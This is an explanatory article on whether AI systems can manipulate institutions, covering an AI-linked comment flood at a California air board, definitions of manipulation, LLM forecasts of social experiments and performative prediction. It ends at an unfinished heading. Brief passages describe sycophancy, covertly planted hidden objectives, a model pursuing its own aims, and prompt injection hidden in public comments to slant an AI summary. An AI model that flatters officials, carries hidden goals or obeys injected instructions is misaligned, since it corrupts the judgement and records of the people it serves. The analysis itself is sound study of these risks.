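# Can AI systems manipulate human institutions? Social prediction, persuasion and policy advice

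## What would count as an AI system manipulating an institution?

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots built on them now talk with voters, draft letters to officials and summarise the documents that officials receive. An institution is a lasting body or set of rules for making binding collective decisions, such as a legislature, a regulator, a court or an election. Institutions take in opinion, evidence and advice mostly as language. Researchers in political science, philosophy and AI safety therefore ask whether systems that predict social behaviour, persuade people and advise officials could steer what institutions decide.

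Such influence can reach an institution through the public, through the channels the institution uses to hear from the public, or through the advice its officials receive. A dispute over gas heaters in California is an example of one of these routes and makes the other two easy to imagine.

### One rule, three routes

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. On June 6, 2025, its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules had taken nearly two years to develop, and the district estimated that they would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board usually receives a handful of public comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The Los Angeles Times, in *Southern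 California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026), traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots advocacy.

It is unclear how far AI was responsible. CiviClick's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times after publication that AI did not write the letters in this campaign. The district's staff contacted roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. The sample is tiny and may be skewed, since someone who never wrote a letter has more reason to reply, and the district drew no firm conclusion from it. The board was also under other pressure. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the Los Angeles Times story, reports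 that a federal prosecutor had threatened a court challenge to any penalty on gas appliances, and that about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but there is no way to test how it would have gone without them.

The South Coast emails are an example of the route through the channels. Some American political campaigns use the route through the public. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* describes how their chatbots take over a text conversation once a voter answers the opening message, which a person has usually written. One vendor told NPR that it had sent two and a half million texts in a year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

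AI is also changing the advice that officials receive. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, tells the public that it may use AI to pick out substantive comments, sort their arguments by theme and summarise them, while people draft the replies. The National Law Review noted that a pilot in one EPA regional office also uses generative AI to draft replies. ProPublica reported that Transportation Department officials want Google's Gemini model to draft the department's rules.

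All of this could happen at one regulator. A resident argues by text with a campaign's chatbot about the price of a new heater and comes away opposed to the fees. A platform writes letters expressing her opposition and that of thousands of others, who may not have been asked. A staff member with 20,000 letters and a deadline asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary, which opens with household costs and mentions asthma in the last line. The board reads the page and votes. The resident's view of the rule, the board's estimate of what residents want and the staff's understanding of the record have all changed. Which of these changes, if any, is manipulation?

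### Where persuasion ends

Persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by bypassing or deceiving their judgement, for example with false claims or a hidden purpose. An institution makes judgements only through its people and procedures, so an AI system manipulates an institution when it manipulates voters or officials, or falsifies the record they rely on, and a binding decision changes as a result. If the chatbot gave the resident accurate reasons and she weighed them, a regulator that later yields to her opinion is doing what regulators in a democracy should do, even though the reasons came from a machine.

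Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, and for AI systems the disagreement matters most in cases where nobody lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups the rival accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It adds that some philosophers doubt that any definition will work.

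Every sentence in the summary that puts asthma last may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation cites a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate. One defence of the surgeon is that any wording will push the patient one way or the other. A summary of 20,000 letters likewise has to leave nearly everything out. The encyclopedia answers this defence with the example of a crowded train, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door. In the same way, having to select material for a summary does not justify selecting it to serve a purpose. But because some selection is unavoidable, an omission alone proves very little, since an honest summary of the same letters might also have put asthma last.

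A second possible test for manipulation is concealment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The objection is that nagging and guilt trips count as manipulation in ordinary speech, even though they are usually obvious. Radim Belohrad answers that the intention behind the influence must be hidden, rather than the influence itself. His version fits the emails well, because board members could see the letters but not who had paid for the campaign, and the consultant who ran it would not tell the Los Angeles Times. It also shows why an AI label alone achieves little. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in its first message, so voters learn that a machine is writing but not what the campaign wants from the conversation.

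Flattery is a hard case for the hidden-intention account. Charm is the first tactic on the encyclopedia's list of things people call manipulation, and language models have a version of it called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and praise their ideas. Suppose an official asks an assistant to check a weak draft and is told that it is excellent. His judgement has been made worse, but perhaps nobody intended that, in which case the hidden-intention account would not call it manipulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, nevertheless count sycophancy among the subtler forms of manipulation, which is consistent with a definition based on method, like the one above. But such a definition is broad, since ordinary tact also softens judgement, and Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably curtail useful educational,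 emotional and commercial applications along with the harmful ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a workable test from Alan Strudler: influence is manipulative if it succeeds "only because the person is unaware of that chain" of events behind it. He offers this as a sufficient condition, not a full definition, since a guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is going on. It is still the most useful test for institutions, because one can apply it to a record. If the board would have given the emails the same weight had it known how each one came to be sent, the campaign persuaded the board. If the weight depended on the board mistaking them for spontaneous letters, the campaign manipulated it, even if every argument in them was sound.

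### Whose influence is it?

A person is usually behind what people call "AI manipulation", so we need to distinguish three parties that could be responsible for it.

One possible manipulator is the user who directs the system. A consultant was behind the opposition campaign in California, and he used CiviClick to run it. Faking grassroots support, or astroturfing, is much older than language models, and AI mainly changes its cost and variety.

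Another is the company or state that builds or configures the system. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* gives an unusually well-documented example. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, presented a tool called SweetREX to the federal housing department. The tool would analyse every housing regulation and recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting it. Lawyers would review the suggestions and agency staff would decide. But the written instructions made elimination "the default case", and staff who disagreed had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. It is unclear whether any rule has changed because of the tool. By Strudler's test, this was not manipulation of the staff, because they could see the default in the instructions. It would have been manipulation if the default had been set in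 a configuration they never saw.

Someone could also configure a model covertly by interfering with its development to plant a hidden objective, which Bengio and colleagues call tampering. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. It has not been established whether anyone could do this in a deployed product, and some experts expect ordinary security to prevent it. The concern is that one person or a small group could gain covert influence over every office that uses the model.

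The remaining possible source of manipulation is the system itself, which can mean two different things. Training can leave a model with sycophancy, or with a slant (a consistent lean on contested questions) that no one chose. A model might also develop aims of its own and influence people to further them. The experiments with planted objectives are only partly relevant to this second possibility, because they show that a model can have an aim its users do not see, but a researcher put the aim there.

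These authors can be very hard to tell apart from the outside. A lobbyist might have produced the summary with asthma in the last line by hiding instructions to the assistant inside a submitted comment, a technique that security researchers call prompt injection. The cause might instead be a vendor's settings or some regularity in the training text, or the summary may simply be a fair account of the letters. Each case would need a different remedy, even though the summary would read the same.

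### Manufactured consent before AI

Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, wrote of the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). The phrase has come to mean producing public agreement by managing what people see and hear, so that the agreement no longer checks those in power. Lippmann started from the premise that citizens respond to a picture of the world that others have assembled for them, since hardly anyone observes a tariff or a foreign war directly. Applied to automated systems, his account predicts that power will gather wherever people rely on a system to learn about events they cannot observe themselves. On this view, officials are as exposed as voters, perhaps more so, because reading summaries is a large part of their job. The prediction would fail if people routinely compared several systems or checked the original sources.

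Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, was more optimistic. In his essay "The Engineering of Consent" (1947), he proposed winning support for ideas the way an engineer builds a bridge, by studying the situation thoroughly and then applying scientific principles and tried practices. He advised working through group leaders. Bernays would expect better prediction of people to make persuasion more effective, and to give the advantage to whichever client commissions the research. Experiments can test this by comparing messages tailored to individuals with a good argument sent to everyone. If the tailored messages do no better, studying the audience in such detail adds little to persuasion.

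Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky borrowed Lippmann's phrase for *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), but their "propaganda model" of the American mass media doesn't require anyone to plan the propaganda. They describe five filters that shape the news: concentrated and profit-seeking ownership, dependence on advertisers, reliance on official and corporate sources, "flak" (organised complaint that deters outlets from running some stories) and anti-communism as a shared creed. Editors absorb these pressures and censor themselves without being ordered to. Applied to language models, the theory predicts that models would lean towards the interests of the firms that own them and the sources that dominate their training text, even if nobody intended it, and would shift when governments or large customers complained. Slants that regularly ran against the owners' interests would be evidence against the theory.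 This extension is speculative, since Herman and Chomsky wrote about newspapers and television, but it is useful because an inquiry that looks only for deliberate manipulation could miss this kind of slant.

### How to read the experiments

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from experiments that share a design. In an invented example, researchers recruit 1,000 people and randomly assign 500 to a chatbot that argues against the heater fees and 500, the comparison group, to a chatbot that talks about something unrelated. Everyone then rates their support for the fees from 0 to 100. Average support is 45 in the first group and 50 in the second, so the treatment effect is a fall of 5 points. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and a news story that moved everyone that week would not change the difference between them. It also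 matters what the comparison group did, because it is easier for a chatbot to outperform no message than to outperform a leaflet or a skilled human canvasser.

How large a 5-point effect is depends on how much answers to the question vary. The standard deviation measures that variation (it is the square root of the average squared distance from the average answer). If the standard deviation is 25 points, the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations, which social scientists conventionally call small. On a question where answers vary less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 standard deviations, which they call medium. The estimate is also subject to chance. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points.

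Preregistration guards against a different problem, selective reporting. Researchers who measure twenty outcomes will, on average, find one "significant" at the usual 5% threshold even if the chatbot has no effect. Publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data stops them from reporting only that outcome.

Some studies count the people who changed their position instead of measuring points on an attitude scale. The Spokesman-Review reported an experiment in which roughly 1 in 10 voters in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the United States, said that a chatbot had moved them from not supporting a candidate to supporting one. These shares cannot be converted into points on a scale, because an average shift of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5, or that a tenth of the group moved by 50 and the rest did not move. The two would have very different consequences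 in a close election.

Reach matters as much as the size of the effect. Experiments usually measure people who took part in the conversation, but the texting vendor told NPR that 5–10% of people respond. If a chatbot shifted those people by 5 points and no one else, the average shift across everyone texted would be 0.25 to 0.5 points.

Even a sound estimate of that kind doesn't show whether the institution's decision changed. Boards and elections decide by thresholds, so even a large swing in public feeling would not have changed the outcome on the South Coast rules unless it led two members to change sides, which would have been enough to pass them. The June vote had no comparison group, so the insiders' belief that the emails mattered remains an informed opinion about a single case.

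## How well can AI systems predict what people will do?

The invented experiment on heater fees needs 1,000 people, money to pay them and probably a few weeks. A campaign with a hundred draft messages and a month until the vote cannot repeat it for every draft. If a language model could forecast the results, the campaign could test all hundred on simulated people and send only the most promising one to real voters. Researchers have checked such forecasts against hundreds of real experiments. The models often predict well which treatments will work better than others, but they have been less reliable on the size of the effects and even less reliable on what a particular person will do.

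### From a profile to a forecast

A simulation usually starts with descriptions of the people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, built each description from a real participant's survey answers. One profile describes a 39-year-old American man with a college education who places himself at 87 on a scale from liberal (0) to conservative (100). He owns a freezer and a washing machine, and he believes that 51% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The model receives the profile and a survey question, and answers as that man might.

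The rest of the procedure copies the design of the real experiment. For the heater fees, a researcher would write profiles of 1,000 local residents and have the model rate support for the fees from 0 to 100 as each resident would. The prompts for 500 of the profiles would also include the chatbot's arguments against the fees. Suppose the simulated respondents give an average rating of 42 with the arguments and 52 without them. The predicted treatment effect is a fall of 10 points. The real experiment found a fall of 5 points, so the model correctly predicted a fall but made it twice as large.

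Some researchers give the model the plan of a study and have it predict the effect directly, without simulating respondents.

How accurate a set of forecasts looks depends on how it is scored. The most common score is the correlation between predicted and real effects, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they lie exactly on a rising straight line. Correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. Suppose three messages move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, but the squared errors add up to 14, the same total as predicting that none of the messages has any effect. Halving the predictions would remove the error. A model can therefore rank messages perfectly but be no help in estimating the size of their effects until someone corrects the scale.

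### Seventy survey experiments

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known positive result in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They then had GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, answer as fictional participants of varying age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the released predictions in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

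GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which is a fairly demanding comparison because averaging many people's guesses cancels out some of their errors. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied 53,298 human forecasts about 100 research projects. The average forecast was quite predictive of the real effect, although forecasters tended to expect larger effects than the studies found.

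GPT-4 also overestimated effects, predicting them to be around twice as large as they really were, according to an account of the *Nature* study by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. He adds that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. That suggests the two sources make partly different mistakes, and that a campaign with both a model and an experienced strategist would do better than a campaign with only one of them.

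Shao and colleagues measured how much the exaggeration increased GPT-4's error. Across the 156 comparisons, its squared error was only 10% lower than the error from predicting zero every time. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor learned from the other studies, the error was 66% lower, which shows that the predictions were informative but on the wrong scale.

They also questioned the common practice of validating a simulation by checking whether its effect is close enough to the human one to count as equivalent. With a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons. But in 42 of those, the real effect was so small that a prediction of zero would also have passed. A simulation that ignored the treatment entirely, with the same amount of random noise, would be expected to pass about 61 times. The other 16 passes are better evidence for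 GPT-4, because predicting zero fails there and a simulation that ignored the treatment would be expected to pass fewer than two of them. GPT-4's answers therefore do respond to the content of the treatments, but a vendor's claim that its simulated public "matches" human results is very little evidence of accuracy if the treatments tested had weak effects.

A newer model made the opposite error, underestimating an effect. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants of two experiments that told people about social norms on climate change. An index of beliefs about those norms moved by 0.351 standard deviations among the human participants and by 0.065 in the simulation. Halving the model's prediction, as GPT-4's results would have suggested, would have increased the error. However, this is one index from one small audit, and the researchers chose to emphasise it after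 seeing the results.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried a harder set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many treatments side by side, so it is closer to a campaign's problem of choosing among messages. Correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A report on the study in the German newspaper taz, *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, describes the drop in accuracy as substantial and says that these megastudies involved field experiments, in which researchers observe people outside a survey.

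### Forecasting results that were not yet public

GPT-4's training text may have included descriptions of the experiments it was forecasting, so a good forecast could be partly memory. The worry is reasonable, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of the two climate experiments in all 20 attempts, although it did not reproduce the published survey figures in a separate probe. To address this, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlations remained high for those studies.

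Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, designed a test to avoid this problem, using studies whose results first became public in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. The models had no web access and saw only the plans that the researchers had registered in advance. They predicted the effect for each outcome, with a range of uncertainty, without simulating any respondents. After screening, the test contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them on randomised experiments.

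OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the newest model in the test, so only the 21 papers released since May 2026 were safe to use for it. On those 862 questions, its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. This was almost half the error of always predicting zero removed, whereas GPT-4's uncorrected predictions had removed a tenth. We cannot attribute all of this improvement to better models, because Vivalt's studies were different and she asked for forecasts directly.

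Exaggeration was also a smaller problem. For the three newest models, the line relating forecasts to results had a slope between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean the forecasts were on the right scale. The models' uncertainty estimates were informative too. Five of the six models gave 80% ranges that contained the real result between 75% and 83% of the time, and wider ranges went with larger errors. A user could therefore rely on the forecasts with narrow ranges and spend a limited budget for human testing on those with wide ones.

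Vivalt acknowledges that some contamination may remain. When she asked the models to report any results they remembered, they reported some for papers she had already excluded because the findings had circulated early, but none for papers in the sample. She also removed papers one at a time, starting with the best-forecast, until about half were gone, and the models still beat the benchmark on the rest. These checks, together with the unpublished studies in the *Nature* archive, make it unlikely that memory explains most of the accuracy.

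Selection is harder to dismiss. The registered plans yielded 14,103 possible questions, but only about a tenth survived, mostly because the others had no clear counterpart in the finished papers. Studies with detailed plans may also be the easiest to forecast, since Vivalt found that longer plans tended to go with smaller errors. A campaign's description of a newly drafted message would be much less detailed than a registered plan for a field trial, so the message's effects may be harder to forecast.

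Accuracy also varies by subject. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested an automated forecasting method on 276 field experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy. The method did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common topics in political campaigns.

### Realistic answers and correct effects

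Companies that sell simulated respondents rarely have a real experiment to compare them with. But they can check whether the averages, the spread and the differences between groups in the simulated answers match those in a survey. Li and Ji call this statistical realism, and their paper is about whether we can learn anything about treatment effects from it.

A simulation can predict an effect correctly even when it gets the averages wrong. In the heater experiment, the comparison group averaged 50 and the group that heard the arguments averaged 45. A simulation that predicted 60 and 55 would miss both averages by 10 points but get the 5-point effect exactly right. One that predicted 49 and 47 would be much closer on both averages but would find an effect of only 2 points. Because an effect is the difference between two averages, errors that are the same in both groups cancel out, while even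 small errors that differ between the groups do not.

Li and Ji tested how often this happens. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and results on a task that could get up to eight trees planted. On individual answers, the models were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, almost as good as standard regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. On the effects of the messages and exercises, the models were off by about 9 points and the regressions by about 4. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on effects was only 0.10.

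Choosing a prompting strategy for its realism could even make predictions of treatment effects less accurate. One strategy in Li and Ji's study showed the model real answers from six similar people. It produced the most realistic answers in all three models, but it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another strategy, which made the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and norms before answering, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations but did not consistently make the answers more realistic.

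Behaviour was the hardest outcome to predict. Among the human participants, tree planting was barely related to belief in climate change (a correlation of 0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, rising to 0.75 when the model reasoned from values. The models appear to infer what people will do from what they say they believe, which would mislead a campaign trying to get people to attend a hearing. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite case, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the new direction, but the predicted behaviour followed no consistent pattern.

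The other studies partly answer this objection. Ashokkumar and colleagues and Vivalt both compared predicted effects with real ones, so neither relies on realism as a stand-in for accuracy. Vivalt's questions also cover behaviour, such as whether visitors to a shop bought something. Li and Ji used small, inexpensive models on a single subject, so larger models might do better. The objection still applies to anyone who defends a simulation on the grounds that its answers are lifelike.

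### Crowds that are too uniform

Critics have long complained that simulated people are too alike. *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists low variety among the main problems with simulations, along with bias, sycophancy and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which models answered questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. The models' answers varied little, and their biases differed by topic.

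Simulated respondents who answer almost identically can still give the right average if a message moves nearly everyone by a little. But their uniformity inflates effects expressed in standard deviations, because the same shift in points equals more standard deviations when answers vary less. It also hides the reactions of minorities. Homeowners with an old furnace and parents of children with asthma might react to the heater fees in opposite ways, and a simulation that gives everyone roughly the typical answer would miss both. Bickley raises this concern about polling and public consultation, where some people already propose simulated respondents as a cheaper substitute for asking the public. He reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples.

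One way to get more varied answers is to train an existing model further on individual people's responses, which is called fine-tuning. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using SocSci210, a dataset they assembled of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies that were new to it, their strongest model's predictions were 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers. When the model had trained on some of a study's conditions, the gain on the remaining conditions was 71%. The second result may matter more for persuasion, because a campaign or platform that has already tested many messages on its audience has this kind of data.

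Fine-tuning addresses the uniformity of models' answers fairly directly. But matching the distribution of people's answers is a form of statistical realism, so Li and Ji's results are a reason not to assume that predictions of treatment effects improved by the same amount.

General-purpose models have not clearly beaten simpler tools at imitating a population. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 models on how well their answers reproduced the statistical properties of a human survey. The best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a conventional statistical model fitted to other respondents and 0.89 for real answers from the same people. In most cases the models recovered the direction of every major effect. The paper recommends them for that purpose but advises researchers to use the cheaper statistical model to plan sample sizes. *Probable but Not Valid*, a separate audit of what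 it calls decision models, mentions that language models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options.

### Simulating a particular person

Predicting what one named individual will do is more ambitious, and more alarming if it works. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model's answers matched the participants' own answers to the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire, 85% as well as the participants matched themselves two weeks later. People's own consistency is a sensible benchmark because changes in their answers limit how accurately anyone can predict them. But the method required a long interview with a willing participant, which a campaign would not normally have.

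Later work has been less encouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study that found that "digital twins", models built to stand in for specific people, do not yet replicate those people's views. *Probable but Not Valid* describes a model that Kim and Lee fine-tuned on the General Social Survey. The model was quite good at filling in answers that individuals had left blank, but less good on questions that nobody had asked before, which are the kind that a campaign about a new rule nearly always raises.

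Some of the apparent skill may come from similarities between survey questions rather than knowledge of the person. Someone who agrees that air pollution is a serious problem will probably agree with a similarly worded item later in the survey. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three recent models with a simple method that relies only on how close two questions are in meaning, and the models did not always do better. The test covered English questions on a narrow subject, so it is not conclusive.

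Predicting individuals' opinions from basic demographics also seems to add little to real data. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) combined model predictions with two large American surveys. The best language models improved the precision of survey averages by between 1.2% and 2.8%. That is useful for a survey that costs millions, but a gain this small is to be expected if age, sex, education and race don't determine most of a person's opinions.

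An AI system can forecast experiments well even if it predicts individuals poorly, because individual errors partly cancel when averaged over hundreds of people. A campaign that sends everyone the same message needs to predict only the average response. Predicting individuals matters more when messages are tailored to each recipient, but whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive is a separate question.

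### Choosing the best of a hundred messages

Even a rough forecast is worth something to a person who can write many messages and choose among them. Suppose there are k messages whose true effects vary around their average with a standard deviation of s points, and that predicted effects have a correlation of r with true effects. If both follow a normal distribution, the message with the highest predicted effect will on average beat a randomly chosen one by about

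r × s × E(k),

where E(k) is the expected value of the largest of k random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top prediction will lie about E(k) standard deviations above the average prediction. True effects follow the predictions only in part, so the expected true effect is only r times as many standard deviations above its own average, and each of those standard deviations is worth s points.

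If s = 1 point, r = 0.6 and k = 100, the gain is 0.6 × 1 × 2.5, or 1.5 points more than the average message achieves, because E(100) is about 2.5. These inputs are illustrative assumptions that no one has measured in a real campaign. Writing 1,000 messages instead of 100 raises the gain only to about 1.9 points. A perfect forecast with 100 messages would gain 2.5 points. GPT-4's tendency to double effects does not reduce the gain, because doubling every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged.

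The forecast also takes much less work than testing the messages on people. To rank the hundred messages equally well by testing, the campaign would need to measure each message's average result with a standard error of about 1.3 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 25, that takes roughly 350 people per message, or 35,000 in all. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the equivalent sample size, which is the amount of domain-specific data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict as well as the language model.

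The assumed correlation is probably the weakest part of the example. GPT-4's figure of 0.81 comes from experiments on many different subjects, and telling strong treatments from weak ones across subjects is easier than ranking a hundred versions of the same argument. The lower correlations in the megastudies also suggest that the assumed figure is too high, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a model's ranking of treatments carries coarser information than it appears to. With r = 0.3, the gain falls to 0.75 points. The spread of the true effects matters just as much. If the standard deviation across the hundred messages is only 0.2 points, even a perfect forecast gains just half a point. A careful campaign would use the model to cut the list from a hundred to ten and then test those ten on people, which is close to how Li and Ji recommend that researchers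 use simulations.

The calculation doesn't take into account why a message works. To examine this kind of misuse, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone pick the most harmful ones from an existing set. A campaign can also mislead people without intending to. If a few of the hundred drafts on heater fees are misleading and change more minds than the others, a campaign that picks the draft with the highest predicted effect will tend to send a misleading one.

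## Does predicting people make a society steerable?

Picking the strongest of a hundred messages gives a campaign a better message, but not yet control over what happens to the heater fees. The worry about steerable societies depends on a further step, from forecasting how people will respond to choosing what they will do collectively. A simple method would be to predict each person's response to every available message or policy, add up the responses, and pick the option with the best total. This method fails if people react to the forecast itself, if a new policy changes the habits that the forecast relied on, or if people copy one another.

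### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of such effects, gives two modern examples. A platform that predicts you will like a video displays it prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

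A public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of residents will write to the air board, and some people write because they expect others to. If the newspaper forecasts x%, then (20 + 0.5x)% of residents write. A forecast of 20% would be wrong because 30% would write, but a forecast of 40% would come true. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one accurate forecast exists, provided the outcome doesn't jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

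More than one forecast can come true if published. If hardly anyone writes when they expect few others to, and most people write when they expect many others to, forecasts that 10% or 70% of people will write might each come true. A trusted forecaster could then choose the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish, and nobody could show afterwards that it had been false.

The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument, now called the Lucas critique, in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). A relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their expectations and plans. Suppose households in a region buy 100,000 gas furnaces a year. From past sales, the regulator estimates that a 10% rise in price cuts purchases by 5%. It announces a fee that will raise prices by 10% in eighteen months and predicts sales of 95,000 a year. People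 with ageing furnaces hurry to replace them, so sales reach 130,000 in the year before the fee and drop to 65,000 in the year after. The old estimate was correct for price changes that took people by surprise, but this time they had notice. Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations.

Language models might do part of this, since they learn from a lot of text in which people reason about announcements and deadlines. Vivalt reported that they forecast the results of new economic trials fairly accurately, which is some evidence that they can handle unfamiliar interventions. But a rule for everyone affects the price of furnaces and what the rest of the region expects, much more than a trial with a few hundred households does.

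### Learning and steering

Machine learning researchers usually assumed that a model has no influence on the data it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They let the distribution of data depend on the deployed model, writing it as D(θ) for a model with settings θ. In one of their examples, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it rates as risky, which can make them more likely to default.

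Suppose 5% of a group of borrowers would default on a cheap loan, and that when a bank predicts a default rate of p%, it charges an interest rate at which (5 + 0.5p)% default. The bank first predicts 5% and observes 7.5%. It retrains on the new data, predicts 7.5% and observes 8.75%. If it keeps retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when, like this one, it is the best model for the data it produces. Because its predictions now match its records, the bank sees no reason to change anything, although twice as many people default as would have on cheap loans. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

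There are therefore two ways to predict well. A firm can fit its model to people as they are, which these researchers call learning, or it can push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable, which they call steering. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of a firm's capacity to steer. Performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

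P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is the set of people and |U| is their number. F is the set of algorithms the firm could deploy. For person u, z(u) is the outcome under the present algorithm and z_f(u) is the outcome under algorithm f. The function dist measures how far apart these outcomes are, E averages over chance, and the sum Σ runs over everyone in U. The supremum, "sup", is the largest average change that any algorithm in F could produce.

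Suppose a platform has three viewers and two alternative algorithms, and the outcome is how many minutes of political video each viewer watches a day. The first algorithm adds 2 minutes for every viewer, an average change of 2. The second adds 6 minutes for two viewers and takes 6 from the third. The measure ignores direction, so the second algorithm's average change is 6, and performative power (P) is 6. But both algorithms raise average viewing by only 2 minutes. Performative power is an upper limit on how far a firm can move the average. A low value rules out large-scale steering, but a firm with a high value may still be unable to move people where it wants.

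The theory suggests that the danger is greatest when a monopoly can personalise its decisions for each user. Hardt and colleagues show that a firm with little performative power gains little by steering people and might as well learn from past data. In their market model, a personalising monopoly has the most power, and competition between two interchangeable services reduces that power to zero. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. The result on competition is less reassuring for chatbots, because people in the model know which firm treats them better and switch to it, while someone who cannot tell that an assistant has a slant has no reason to switch.

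A firm can measure this power without a theory of society by showing two versions of its service to random groups of users. The difference between the groups gives a minimum value for P. Hardt and colleagues also propose using existing estimates of how much more often people choose whatever is at the top of a list. To extend such estimates to a whole population, they have to assume that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another viewer does.

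### When people copy one another

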